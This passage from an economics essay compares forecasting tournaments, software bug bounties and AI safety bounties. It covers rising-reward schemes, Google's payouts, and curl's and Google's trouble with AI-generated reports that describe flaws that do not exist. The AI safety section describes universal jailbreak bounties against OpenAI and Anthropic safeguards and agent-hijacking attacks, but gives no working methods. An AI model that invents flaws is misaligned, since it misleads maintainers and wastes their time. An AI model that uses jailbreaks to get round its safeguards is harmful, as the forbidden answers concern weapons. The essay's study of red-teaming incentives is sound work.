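| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

As late as the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus could find no clear trend in the gap between professional forecasters and bots. A year later the gap had nearly closed. In the latest results, Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points, which is far too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring.

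The spring results also show how much a peer score depends on the competition. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points per question against the other bots, while the top bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professional team. The same forecasts could earn a bot far fewer points in a stronger field.

Within a year, AI systems have gone from trailing people to winning the open Cup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a system from the company Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that this was the first time an AI had won.

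The order of finish says less. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reproduces the leaderboard for 20 August, when a bot called laertes led with 661 points and Mantic's was fifth with 533. If Eclibra is right that Mantic won, it made up that gap in the last few weeks. In the earlier example, a forecaster who honestly says 60% against a field at 50% has a total with a standard deviation of 140 points after 50 questions, so a lead of 128 can easily be luck. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the results bear out his view that AI forecasters are now close to the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from a separate benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.)

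### What the prize still buys

Hiding the Community Prediction was supposed to make each contestant work out her own estimate. She can now ask a model for one, so the hidden period stops her from copying the crowd's forecast but not from copying a public estimate. If every contestant copies the same estimate, the peer score handles it well, because they all score about zero. The problem arises when some contestants don't copy it, as in the example with 51 entrants.

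Bots can be weak entrants too. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, nearly 12 points worse than the team of ten. That difference is about as large as the average value of the supplier research, 12.8 points. So the tournament produced a useful, tested list of bots worth using. A sponsor could use them to set opening prices for a year, which would probably be more valuable to her than the forecasts on Tesla deliveries.

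It is less clear that the prizes bring out facts nobody had. GreeneiBot2's maker says it runs several news and web searches in parallel, reads the pages that will settle each question, and averages repeated forecasts. This is skilled use of public information. The scoring gives no extra reward for gathering new information, for example by phoning a supplier.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that people keep one advantage over AI, because an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. It describes a case in which Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts without an actual signal from the US Federal Reserve, and were right. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, and one case is weak evidence. Its stronger argument is that Metaculus' questions are all short-term, so the results may not carry over to forecasts several years ahead.

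A sponsor could write the cheap model into the rules. She would run a few good models on each question when the hidden period ends, combine their answers, and score every contestant against that number instead of against the other entrants:

100 × (ln r − ln m),

where m is the probability the models gave to what happened. Someone who copies the models scores exactly zero, however many careless people enter, and extra accounts no longer change anyone else's score. (They could still collect extra shares of the pool.) The rule fails when the models miss something obvious, such as an announcement made that morning, and it then pays everyone who reads the news. That is a reason to run the models as late as possible and to give them a search tool.

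In the tournament with 51 entrants, this rule would give the researcher the whole $5,000, or $100 for each of 50 questions. If the research costs $50 a question, that covers her costs, or those of two people who separately make the same phone calls and split the pool. If three people did so, they would all lose money.

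## Software bug bounties: rising rewards, known flaws and invalid reports

Unlike a forecasting tournament, which can pay people for improving on a baseline, a software bug bounty usually has no baseline. The company sets an amount for the first valid report of a security flaw and pays it whether the finder worked for a month or five minutes.

Companies have posted rewards like this for about thirty years. In October 1995 Netscape, which then made the leading web browser, offered cash and merchandise for flaws in a test version of Navigator 2.0. Few others followed at first, and the next regular buyers were brokers. The security firm iDefense began buying flaws from independent researchers in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative in 2005. Mozilla started paying for flaws in its browser in 2004, Google in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, run bounties for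 other organisations. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

Some brokers resell flaws to buyers who may want to exploit them. Wang, Banchio and colleagues note in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) that these brokers tend to offer far more than companies do, but only for a narrow selection of flaws.

### A price posted before anyone knows the cost

Suppose a company offers $500 for every flaw found in a new web application. A standard automated scan that costs $200 would find ten flaws. Another five would each take a skilled researcher about $400 of work to find. The company pays $7,500 for all fifteen, and $5,000 of that goes to whoever runs the scan first.

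In a bug bounty, the list of flaws that a competent person would find with freely available tools corresponds to the public estimate. The $5,000 is a correction payment, and the company could have avoided nearly all of it by running the scan before posting the bounty.

The remaining $2,500 is the information payment, and it may not be enough. If a researcher's $400 searches succeed only half the time, each find costs her $800 on average, and she won't search. Raising the reward to $1,000 would make searching worthwhile, but it would also raise the payment for the scan's ten flaws to $10,000. Similarly, a sponsor who raises b in a badly opened LMSR also pays more for correcting the opening price.

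Most companies pay more for severe flaws, but this helps only in part, since a severe flaw can be easy to find. A bounty can also make a company pay for reports it used to get for free, because, as Ozment (2004) points out in *Bug Auctions*, some security analysts already reported flaws for the sake of their reputations.

### Raising the reward until somebody claims it

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) wanted a bounty to measure security as well as improve it. Buyers can't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so software makers have little reason to spend money on security. He proposed measuring a product's security by the cost of breaking into it.

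As Ozment describes the scheme, the reward starts low and rises steadily until someone reports a valid flaw, then drops back to its starting level. Less serious flaws earn a fixed fraction of it. A trusted third party checks the reports and makes the payments, so the company can't dishonestly dismiss a report as a duplicate. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100, rises by $1 an hour and stands at $436 after two weeks without a report. The company can then argue that a flaw costs more than $436 to find. It could also buy a flaw in a competitor's product for $100 and advertise the difference.

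Ozment treats a rising bounty as an auction in which one buyer raises the price until one of many sellers accepts it. He prefers this to sealed bids, or to an auction where sellers undercut one another, because a reward is always on offer. With the other formats, someone who has found a flaw might sell it to criminals while waiting for the bidding to close.

Suppose a product has one flaw, which Alice can find at a cost of $800 and Bob at a cost of $1,500, and the company offers a flat $5,000 reward. If both search and each has an even chance of being first, Alice expects to make $1,700 and Bob $1,000, so both have a reason to search. The company pays $5,000 for a flaw that Alice could have found for $800, and whoever finds it second earns nothing for the duplicate report.

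Now suppose the reward starts at $100 and rises by $100 a day. If Alice knows Bob's cost, she can wait until just before the reward reaches $1,500. If she knows only that every cost between zero and $2,000 is equally likely, auction theory gives her best price as

c + ($2,000 − c)/n,

where c is her own cost and n is the number of testers. With two testers that is $1,400, and with five it is $1,040.

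| Reward scheme | Days before Alice claims | Company pays | Testers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $5,000, both search | 0 | $5,000 | $2,700 |
| Rising, Alice knows Bob's cost | 14 | about $1,500 | about $700 |
| Rising, two testers, costs private | 13 | $1,400 | $600 |
| Rising, five testers, costs private | 9.4 | $1,040 | $240 |
| Rising, Alice and Bob agree to hold out for $4,000 | 39 | $4,000 | $3,200 |

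The table leaves out the time it takes to find the flaw. A flat $1,000 would have been cheaper than any of these, but the company would have had to know that somebody could find the flaw for less than that.

With two testers, the rising reward saves the company $3,600 but leaves the flaw open for 13 more days, so it is the better choice only if each day of delay costs the company less than about $277. Delay may cost very little before a product's release, when no customers are at risk, but a serious flaw could easily cost more than $277 a day after release. Ozment also finds the case for the scheme much clearer before release.

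The scheme also makes the budget easier to predict. Ozment's formula for the total is the daily increase times the length of the programme, plus the starting reward times the number of flaws. At $100 a day for 60 days, with a starting reward of $100, twelve full-value flaws cost at most $7,200, regardless of when the reports arrive. At a flat $5,000 each, they would cost $60,000. Only the second part of the formula grows with the number of flaws, so a low starting reward protects a company whose product has many more flaws than it expected.

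The price is less reliable as a measure of security. When Alice claims $1,400, the company learns that finding the flaw cost her no more than that. But the company can't conclude from the unclaimed $1,300 reward the day before that finding the flaw cost more than $1,300, because Alice could have found it for $800.

### Waiting, collusion and reputation

A tester who has found a flaw has already paid for the search, so while the reward keeps rising, only the risk that someone else will report the flaw first gives her a reason to report it. Suppose the reward starts at $100 and rises by $100 a day, and there is a 5% chance each day that someone else will report the flaw. She does best to wait until the reward reaches about $1,900, on day 18. If it rose by only $50 a day, she would report at $950, but she would still wait 17 days. A slower rise therefore saves the company money but doesn't get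 the flaw reported much sooner.

The scheme depends on testers being likely to find the same flaws. Ozment discusses an argument by Eric Rescorla that flaws may be scattered more or less at random. If so, Bob is unlikely to find the same flaw as Alice, and she can wait for a very large reward. A flat reward gives her no reason to wait, unless she expects the company to raise it.

Any valid report, even of a minor flaw, resets the reward to its starting level, which gives the tester some reason to hurry. The reset also lets the company cheat by having somebody report a planted flaw when the reward gets too high. Ozment thinks companies that care about their reputations would mostly avoid this, since each report makes the product look worse. He also proposes that the third party hold the promised money and that the company commit to a minimum budget or duration.

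Testers could agree to wait, as in the last row of the table. To discourage this, Ozment proposes keeping the number of testers secret and letting them stay anonymous. Alice and Bob then can't be sure that nobody else is searching, and neither can tell whether the other broke the agreement. Collusion with an insider is harder to stop. An engineer could plant a flaw, tell an outside tester where it is, and share the reward. Legal penalties and sting operations might deter some of this, though Ozment doubts that a company could rule it out.

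Public credit can replace some of the cash. If having her name in the security notice is worth $300 to Alice, she'll do $800 of work for $500. But public notices may hurt the company's reputation, because customers who count security fixes may conclude that a well-tested product is insecure.

Starting with a low reward is hard because testers have to learn a product before they can find flaws in it. Ozment therefore suggests a high reward at the beginning to attract them, which gives up some of the savings from starting low. McCluskey had a similar worry about markets that start thin. Ozment also suggests withholding part of a reward if attackers exploit the flaw before the company has fixed it. Otherwise a tester could collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals to use in the last few days before the fix.

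### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google left the rewards in its main bounty programme almost unchanged from 2013 until July 2024. It then raised the maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. The maximum for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, who all have positions at Google, compared the flaws that researchers reported before and after the change.

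The study counted flaws that Google's reviewers had confirmed as vulnerabilities, excluding duplicates and flaws found through special grants and events. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the programme received 957 of these from 487 researchers, including flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October 2024. For comparison, the study used 367 flaws reported by 199 researchers to two Google programmes whose posted rewards hadn't changed.

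The main programme went from about 37 flaws a month to about 50, an increase of 12.9 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0). The comparison programmes went from 14.9 to 16.5, which could easily be chance. Two stricter tests for a sudden jump or a change of trend in July 2024 were less conclusive (p-values of about 0.09), possibly because flaws take weeks or months to find.

The effect was much larger for the most valuable reports. In the table, elasticity is the percentage increase in the number of flaws divided by the percentage increase in the average payment.

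| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

A flaw's tier describes the system it is in, and its severity describes the attack. An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the average payment would bring in about 21% more flaws. For Tier 0, the average payment rose from $7,417 to $16,626 and the number of flaws per month rose tenfold, but the counts are small, with six flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it.

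If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports, Google's spending on Tier 0 flaws rose by about $53,000 a month, of which only about $3,100, or 6%, was extra money for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. Each additional flaw cost about $17,600. Across all types, the upper estimate of the share spent on flaws that would have been reported anyway is 64%. The true share is lower because some of the rise in the average payment came from a better mix of flaws. But the difference between 6% and anything near 64% suggests that Google was right to raise the top rewards the most.

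The evidence is weaker than it looks from the Tier 0 row. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, leaving 500 flaws from 266 researchers, the overall increase disappeared, though Tier 0 flaws and high-quality reports still increased. The launch of the cloud programme may have caused the overall increase, or a large grant in December may have drawn the best researchers away from non-cloud work. Google also redrew its reward categories when it raised the amounts, so reviewers may have used the Tier 0 label more readily afterwards. Average payments rose by 76% even in the comparison programmes, where posted rewards hadn't changed, so payments can vary a lot for other reasons.

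Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer flaws overall afterwards, as usually happens when people lose interest or move on. Newcomers made up the difference, and found a larger share of the flaws than in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023. But the veterans found more Tier 0 flaws and submitted more high-quality reports than before, so the higher rewards seem to have redirected their effort.

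The number of people joining each month hardly changed. A small group of unusually productive newcomers accounted for most of the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that some researchers come across flaws during other work and will report them for any reasonable payment, while others hunt for flaws professionally and go where the pay is best. If that's right, a higher reward for easy flaws mostly pays the first group more for reports it would have sent anyway.

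The study doesn't show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same flaws. If so, even some of the Tier 0 money was a correction payment.

### The easy finds come first

A flat reward pays best at the beginning, when the easy flaws are still there. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, by Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, models a group of researchers as finding ln(10t + 1) potential flaws in t units of time. They find 2.4 in the first unit, 0.65 in the second and 0.39 in the third, so at a flat reward the second unit of work pays 73% less than the first.

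Laszka and colleagues cite a study of HackerOne by Maillart and colleagues, which found that rewards did not grow fast enough to match the increasing difficulty of finding flaws, so security researchers tended to move on to newly launched programmes. A new bounty is therefore likely to attract many people who are good at finding the easy flaws and who then leave.

Reviewers don't necessarily find the same flaws easy. In an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. A company that wants the harder flaws found therefore needs many reviewers, and each will also report the easy ones.

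Studies disagree about whether the supply of flaws runs out. Rescorla examined 1,675 recorded flaws and found little or no sign that it does. Ozment and Schechter later found strong evidence that flaws in the oldest code of the OpenBSD operating system were running out, and Ozment found that different people often discovered the same flaw. Even where the supply is shrinking, new conditions can reveal more flaws. Ozment notes that companies often get a burst of reports just after a release, when customers start using the product in ways the testers hadn't anticipated. Better tools have a similar effect. The file-transfer program curl is almost thirty years old, yet its release of 14 October 2026 fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

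### Paying to check reports

Someone at the company has to read every report and decide whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The company pays for this work, called triage, even when it owes no reward.

Suppose a valid report is worth $2,000 to a company, the reward is $500, and checking any report costs $100. If half the reports are valid, the company spends $200 on checking per valid report and gains $1,300. If one in twenty is valid, it spends $2,000 on checking per valid report and loses $500. It breaks even when about 6.7% of reports are valid.

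Invalid reports were common long before AI. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne at one point marked 54%. HackerOne then let companies require a minimum ratio of valid to invalid reports from each researcher, or limit how many reports a researcher could submit in a given time. It said these measures reduced the invalid share to around 25%.

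Laszka and colleagues model why researchers send so many invalid reports. Each researcher divides her time between looking for potential flaws and checking the ones she has found. She earns a reward for every valid report and loses nothing for an invalid one, so if the company has no rule against invalid reports, her best strategy is to submit every potential flaw without checking any. In their main example, only one in five potential flaws is real.

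They compare three rules, each at its best setting. When all researchers are equally good at checking, the company's result improves by 70% with a minimum accuracy requirement, 55% with a limit on the number of reports, and 69% with a deduction from the researcher's earnings for each invalid report. When some researchers are much worse at checking, the gains are 31%, 13% and 52%. The deduction does best here because each researcher can decide how much checking is worth her while, whereas a single accuracy requirement may be too strict for some and too lax for others. The limit on reports is the easiest to get wrong, and if it's too tight, the company can end up worse off than with no rule.

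### curl and Google stop paying

curl, which many other programs use to transfer data over the internet, had a paid bounty from April 2019. It had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, when the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the programme from 31 January 2026. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called it quite successful. The problem was the volume of reports that AI tools had made up, which took volunteers a long time to disprove. A notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* blamed the bounty for "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

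The flow of reports fell substantially after the bounty ended, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so he couldn't be sure why. (It went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.)

The lull ended, and by autumn curl was getting more reports than it could handle, even though it offered no money. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The new ones were long and usually accurate, and every one of the hundreds that arrived over a few months had involved AI. Most concerned minor problems that users were unlikely ever to meet. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. From 26 October they asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that others could help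 assess them.

Ending the payments therefore seems to have removed one reason to invent flaws, but people had other reasons to report them, such as public credit. Each confirmed vulnerability gets an official number and a published notice.

Other programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, mostly because of false or low-quality reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

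Google's programme for its open-source software, one of the two comparison programmes in Wang and colleagues' study, had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw since August 2022. In March 2026 Google complained that some AI reports contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and that others described real coding mistakes in places where they could do no harm. It began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some minor flaws (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

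The pause doesn't cover attacks on the software's supply chain, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, Google is pointing researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to the code (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Both projects stopped paying because they received so many invalid reports. By October, most of curl's reports were correct but too trivial to be worth the work, while most of Google's were still wrong.

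### Deposits, track records and proofs

Schechter proposed charging testers the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues say that nobody has adopted this fee, because it would keep many researchers away. A deposit that the company returns for a valid report would cost honest researchers much less.

In the earlier example, the reward is $500 and the company spends $100 on checking a report. Suppose a reporter pays $1 for an AI model to produce a possible flaw that has a 5% chance of being real, and could test it himself for $10. He expects to make $24 if he submits it untested, and $14 if he tests it first and submits it only if it's real. So he doesn't test, and the company pays an average of $2,500 in checking and rewards for each valid flaw.

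Suppose a company pays $600 per valid flaw and requires a $35 deposit, forfeited if the report is invalid. A researcher with a doubtful report would lose about $9 on average by submitting it untested, but would make $14 by testing it first. He therefore tests it himself, at a tenth of what checking it would cost the company. A researcher who is 90% sure of her report gives up only $3.50 on average.

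Deposits have drawbacks. The company gains by rejecting reports, so somebody else should hold the money, as in Schechter's scheme. Whoever holds it should also return the deposit for a real flaw that somebody else reported first, because the second finder can't know about the earlier report. Some people may be unable to send the money, or unwilling to risk it on a stranger's judgement. A project that pays no rewards, like curl, would be asking people to risk their own money to help it.

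Requiring a good track record avoids the payments but shuts out newcomers. In Google's main programme, newcomers accounted for much of the increase in flaws after July 2024. Stenberg says most reports to a project like curl come from first-time reporters. A record that follows researchers from one programme to another, as on HackerOne, would help the experienced ones. But someone who can open new accounts for free can abandon a bad record and get round a limit on the number of reports per person. The deduction that Laszka and colleagues favour has a similar weakness, since a new account has no earnings to deduct from. The best combination is probably to let people with good records submit without a deposit and to ask everyone else for one.

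Requiring proof of a flaw reduces the cost of checking reports. Schechter's earlier scheme called for a program that demonstrated the flaw. For certain kinds of report, Google asked in March 2026 for evidence such as an automated reproduction or an accepted fix, according to CSO Online (2026). If a computer can run the demonstration and confirm the result for $5, the company in the example breaks even when only one report in 300 is valid.

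A working demonstration can show that something goes wrong without showing that it matters. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all with demonstrations, from a free scanning service run by Anthropic. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards. If reviewing each report took $100 of a maintainer's time, the cost was $900 per confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg says that AI tools now produce a good demonstration with a prompt or two, so a demonstration no longer shows that a person put in much effort.

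*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, a May 2026 paper on the economics of software flaws, predicts that companies will pay less for suspected flaws and more for reports that reduce the cost of fixing them. Their prices are already moving that way. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports a higher top reward for Android, while SecurityWeek reports that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. A complete attack on Chrome can still earn up to $250,000. Google said in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* that AI had made it much easier to explain a flaw's cause, propose a fix and find variants of known problems. Mozilla likewise reserves its highest reward for breaches of its best-defended boundaries, according to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

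A company can also run the AI tools itself before offering to pay anyone else. Google's own agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web applications, according to Keverenge. Stenberg reasoned that if Anthropic hadn't sent its 45 findings, somebody else would probably have found and reported them separately.

Those tools can also find serious flaws. In September an Anthropic employee used the same scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third flaw the project had rated high severity since 2021, and curl paid nothing for it.

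## AI safety bounties: OpenAI, Anthropic and payment for improving on a baseline

The flaws that curl and Google paid for were mistakes in particular pieces of code. After fixing one, engineers can repeat the attack and confirm that it no longer works. AI companies now also offer bounties for finding bad behaviour in their models, such as giving detailed help with a biological weapon, and these failures are harder to confirm and fix. A model may answer a forbidden question one time in five, or too vaguely to be useful. Blocking one way of getting the answer can leave others open. Companies replace their models every few months, so a report about the old model may not apply to the new one.

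Companies were slow to pay for reports of safety flaws in AI models' behaviour. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a bounty for software flaws in 2023 but asked researchers to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already paying invited outsiders to find safety flaws in a chatbot's answers when Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported, not quite accurately, that no technology company had a formal process for doing so. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared seven AI companies and listed only Anthropic as offering a bounty for universal jailbreaks, meaning single reusable prompts or methods that get a model to answer a whole set of forbidden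 questions.

### The prizes so far

OpenAI's biology bounty began with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes and also allowed smaller awards for partial success. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

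Halving the number of questions may have mattered as much as doubling the money. A method that gets a usable answer to any one question 80% of the time would have an 11% chance of answering all ten in a single run and a 33% chance of answering all five. If the new questions were no harder than the old ones, an entrant using this method was three times as likely to win.

Anthropic started earlier and has published more about what happened. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased set of safety filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one method that worked on all ten.

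In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first entrant passed all eight on the sixth day, and four had by the end. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes and gave the other two entrants a combined $25,000 that it hadn't promised. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the $55,000 came to about $15 an hour.

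Anthropic returned to an invitation-only bounty in May 2025 and raised the top reward to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). By 2026 the top reward was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### What each rule pays for

Most of these prizes have gone only to the first person to succeed, though OpenAI's July 2026 announcement no longer includes the word "first". Paying only the first caps the company's cost but leaves each entrant with a small chance of payment. Suppose ten people each consider spending 100 hours on a $50,000 prize, and each values an hour at $100 and has a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If all ten search, each has about a 9% chance of being first, which is worth about $4,460, and the work costs each of them $10,000.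 Even an entrant with no rivals would only break even. So the company, like Metaculus, depends on people who enjoy the work or want the reputation.

If the company paid everyone who succeeded, each entrant could expect to recover her $10,000. The company would get two jailbreaks on average, and its expected bill would rise from about $45,000 to $100,000. Whether the second jailbreak is worth $50,000 depends on whether it exploits the same weakness as the first. The company could test this by blocking the first jailbreak and checking whether the second still works. If it does, the second finder has given the company new information.

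OpenAI admits only vetted applicants, and Anthropic has done the same except in its public challenge. Anthropic says it does this because a small group can get timely feedback. Vetting also keeps out the kind of invalid reports that led curl to end its payments, and makes it harder for people with bad intentions to practise with the company's help. The drawback is that fewer people search for flaws. After Google raised its rewards, newcomers supplied much of the increase in reported flaws.

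Checking entries needn't be expensive, which weakens one argument for vetting. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chats in the public challenge, too many for people to read in a week. Anthropic had Claude compare entrants' answers with those of a model without safeguards and decide whether they contained enough of the same detail. This grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that a second run would have changed the outcome for 0.26%. The grader also gave entrants immediate feedback on whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out, so Anthropic thinks its challenge was easier than a real attack. As a compromise, the Effective Altruism Forum post suggests letting newcomers qualify in a test environment where an AI model marks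 their attempts.

OpenAI also makes entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. This prevents anyone from publishing a working jailbreak before the company can respond. But it also takes away the public credit that made some software testers willing to work for less, so OpenAI has to offer more cash to attract the same people. And because new entrants can't tell which weaknesses OpenAI already knows about, an entrant may spend her 100 hours rediscovering one. Anthropic, by contrast, named the winners of its public challenge after it ended.

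Partial awards at the company's discretion are hard for entrants to value. Suppose an entrant has a 10% chance of winning $50,000 and a 40% chance of getting four of five answers. If she knows that four answers earn $10,000, her expected winnings are $9,000. If she guesses that OpenAI would pay $1,000, they are $5,400. If the work would cost her $8,000, she enters only if OpenAI publishes the amounts.

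A published price for every question could waste a lot of money, though. In Anthropic's public challenge, all 339 participants passed the first question and only four passed the eighth. At $1,000 for each question passed, Anthropic would have paid $339,000 for the first question alone, nearly all of it for a result it already had. Payments should start at about the question where most people fail, which the company can find with a small trial.

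In May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that others had already posted on social media or forums, if they concerned biological threats. Its announcement doesn't mention a reward, and according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the submission form doesn't promise one. Money for such reports would be a pure correction payment, because the method is already public. A small fee might be worthwhile if it cost less than having staff search the forums. A large one would encourage people to post a new jailbreak under one name and report it under another, earning both the reward and the publicity without signing anything.

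### What an unclaimed prize shows

Nobody won Anthropic's $15,000 prize in 2024, possibly because the safeguard was strong, the reward was too low to attract enough effort, or Anthropic invited too few capable people. The unclaimed prize alone isn't enough to tell which, but the published count of participants' hours helps.

Suppose every hour of searching has the same small chance of success. If a universal jailbreak took 1,000 hours to find on average, 3,000 hours of searching would fail to find one only 5% of the time. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that people like these would need more than 1,000 hours on average. If Anthropic had invited ten people who each spent 20 hours, an unclaimed prize would have ruled out only averages below about 67 hours by the same standard.

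Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of testing still leaves considerable uncertainty about a safeguard's strength. The public challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours would produce none about 44% of the time. Anthropic could easily have found none in 2024 even if the safeguard was no stronger than the one an entrant beat in 2025. The tests also differed in that the public one had fewer questions and anyone could enter.

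How long entrants keep trying depends on the reward. The 183 entrants averaged about 16 hours each, so most of them can't have tried for very long. If a success takes 1,000 hours, a $15,000 reward pays $15 an hour. Someone who wants $100 an hour should give up unless she expects to succeed within 150 hours. An attacker with a large budget and a strong motive would keep going, so an unclaimed $15,000 reward is weak evidence about what that attacker could do.

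A company can test whether a reward was too low by raising it and changing nothing else. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 when it raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 on 9 July 2026. The model left the programme on 27 July, after which only its successor, GPT-5.6, was in scope. Outsiders can't draw any conclusion from the change because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won the $25,000, how many people had tried, or for how long. Anthropic's public challenge doesn't isolate the effect of money either. The first successes came three days after it offered a reward, but by then people had also had three more days to practise.

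A company can also avoid paying a prize by making its model refuse every question, which would make the model useless. Anthropic acknowledged that its 2024 prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run. In automated tests, a later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% and the computing cost by about 24%. A company that reports an unclaimed prize should therefore publish the model's refusal rate on ordinary questions and the number of hours people spent trying to win it.

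### OpenAI's public bounty and a critic

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can apply to join. It covers attacks in which text written by an outsider takes control of a user's AI agent, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI's examples are those that make a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. Excluding what a search engine can find is a sensible way to write the public estimate into the rules, because it stops OpenAI from paying for information that is already public.

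According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all define their bounties too narrowly. The main evidence is that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, with an average payout over the previous three months of $250, the programme's minimum.

Only part of this can be checked against other accounts. The post dates the programme to July 2025, which conflicts with OpenAI's own launch date of 25 March 2026. A few days after the launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported that Bugcrowd's page showed two rewarded reports, with an average payout of $500, so a total of six some months later is plausible. The $250 average is possible only if it excludes those first two payments, because with them, six payments of at least $250 would average at least $333. Even if the post's figures are right, they don't show why there were so few awards. DIGIT reported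 at the time that OpenAI's bounty for software flaws had rewarded 417 reports, but that programme had been running since 2023.

The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already robust. The other possibilities are that few people had heard of the programme, or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules strictly to save money. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is right, because it doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects. The author wants OpenAI to publish examples of both, with the amounts, and to advertise the bounty inside ChatGPT.

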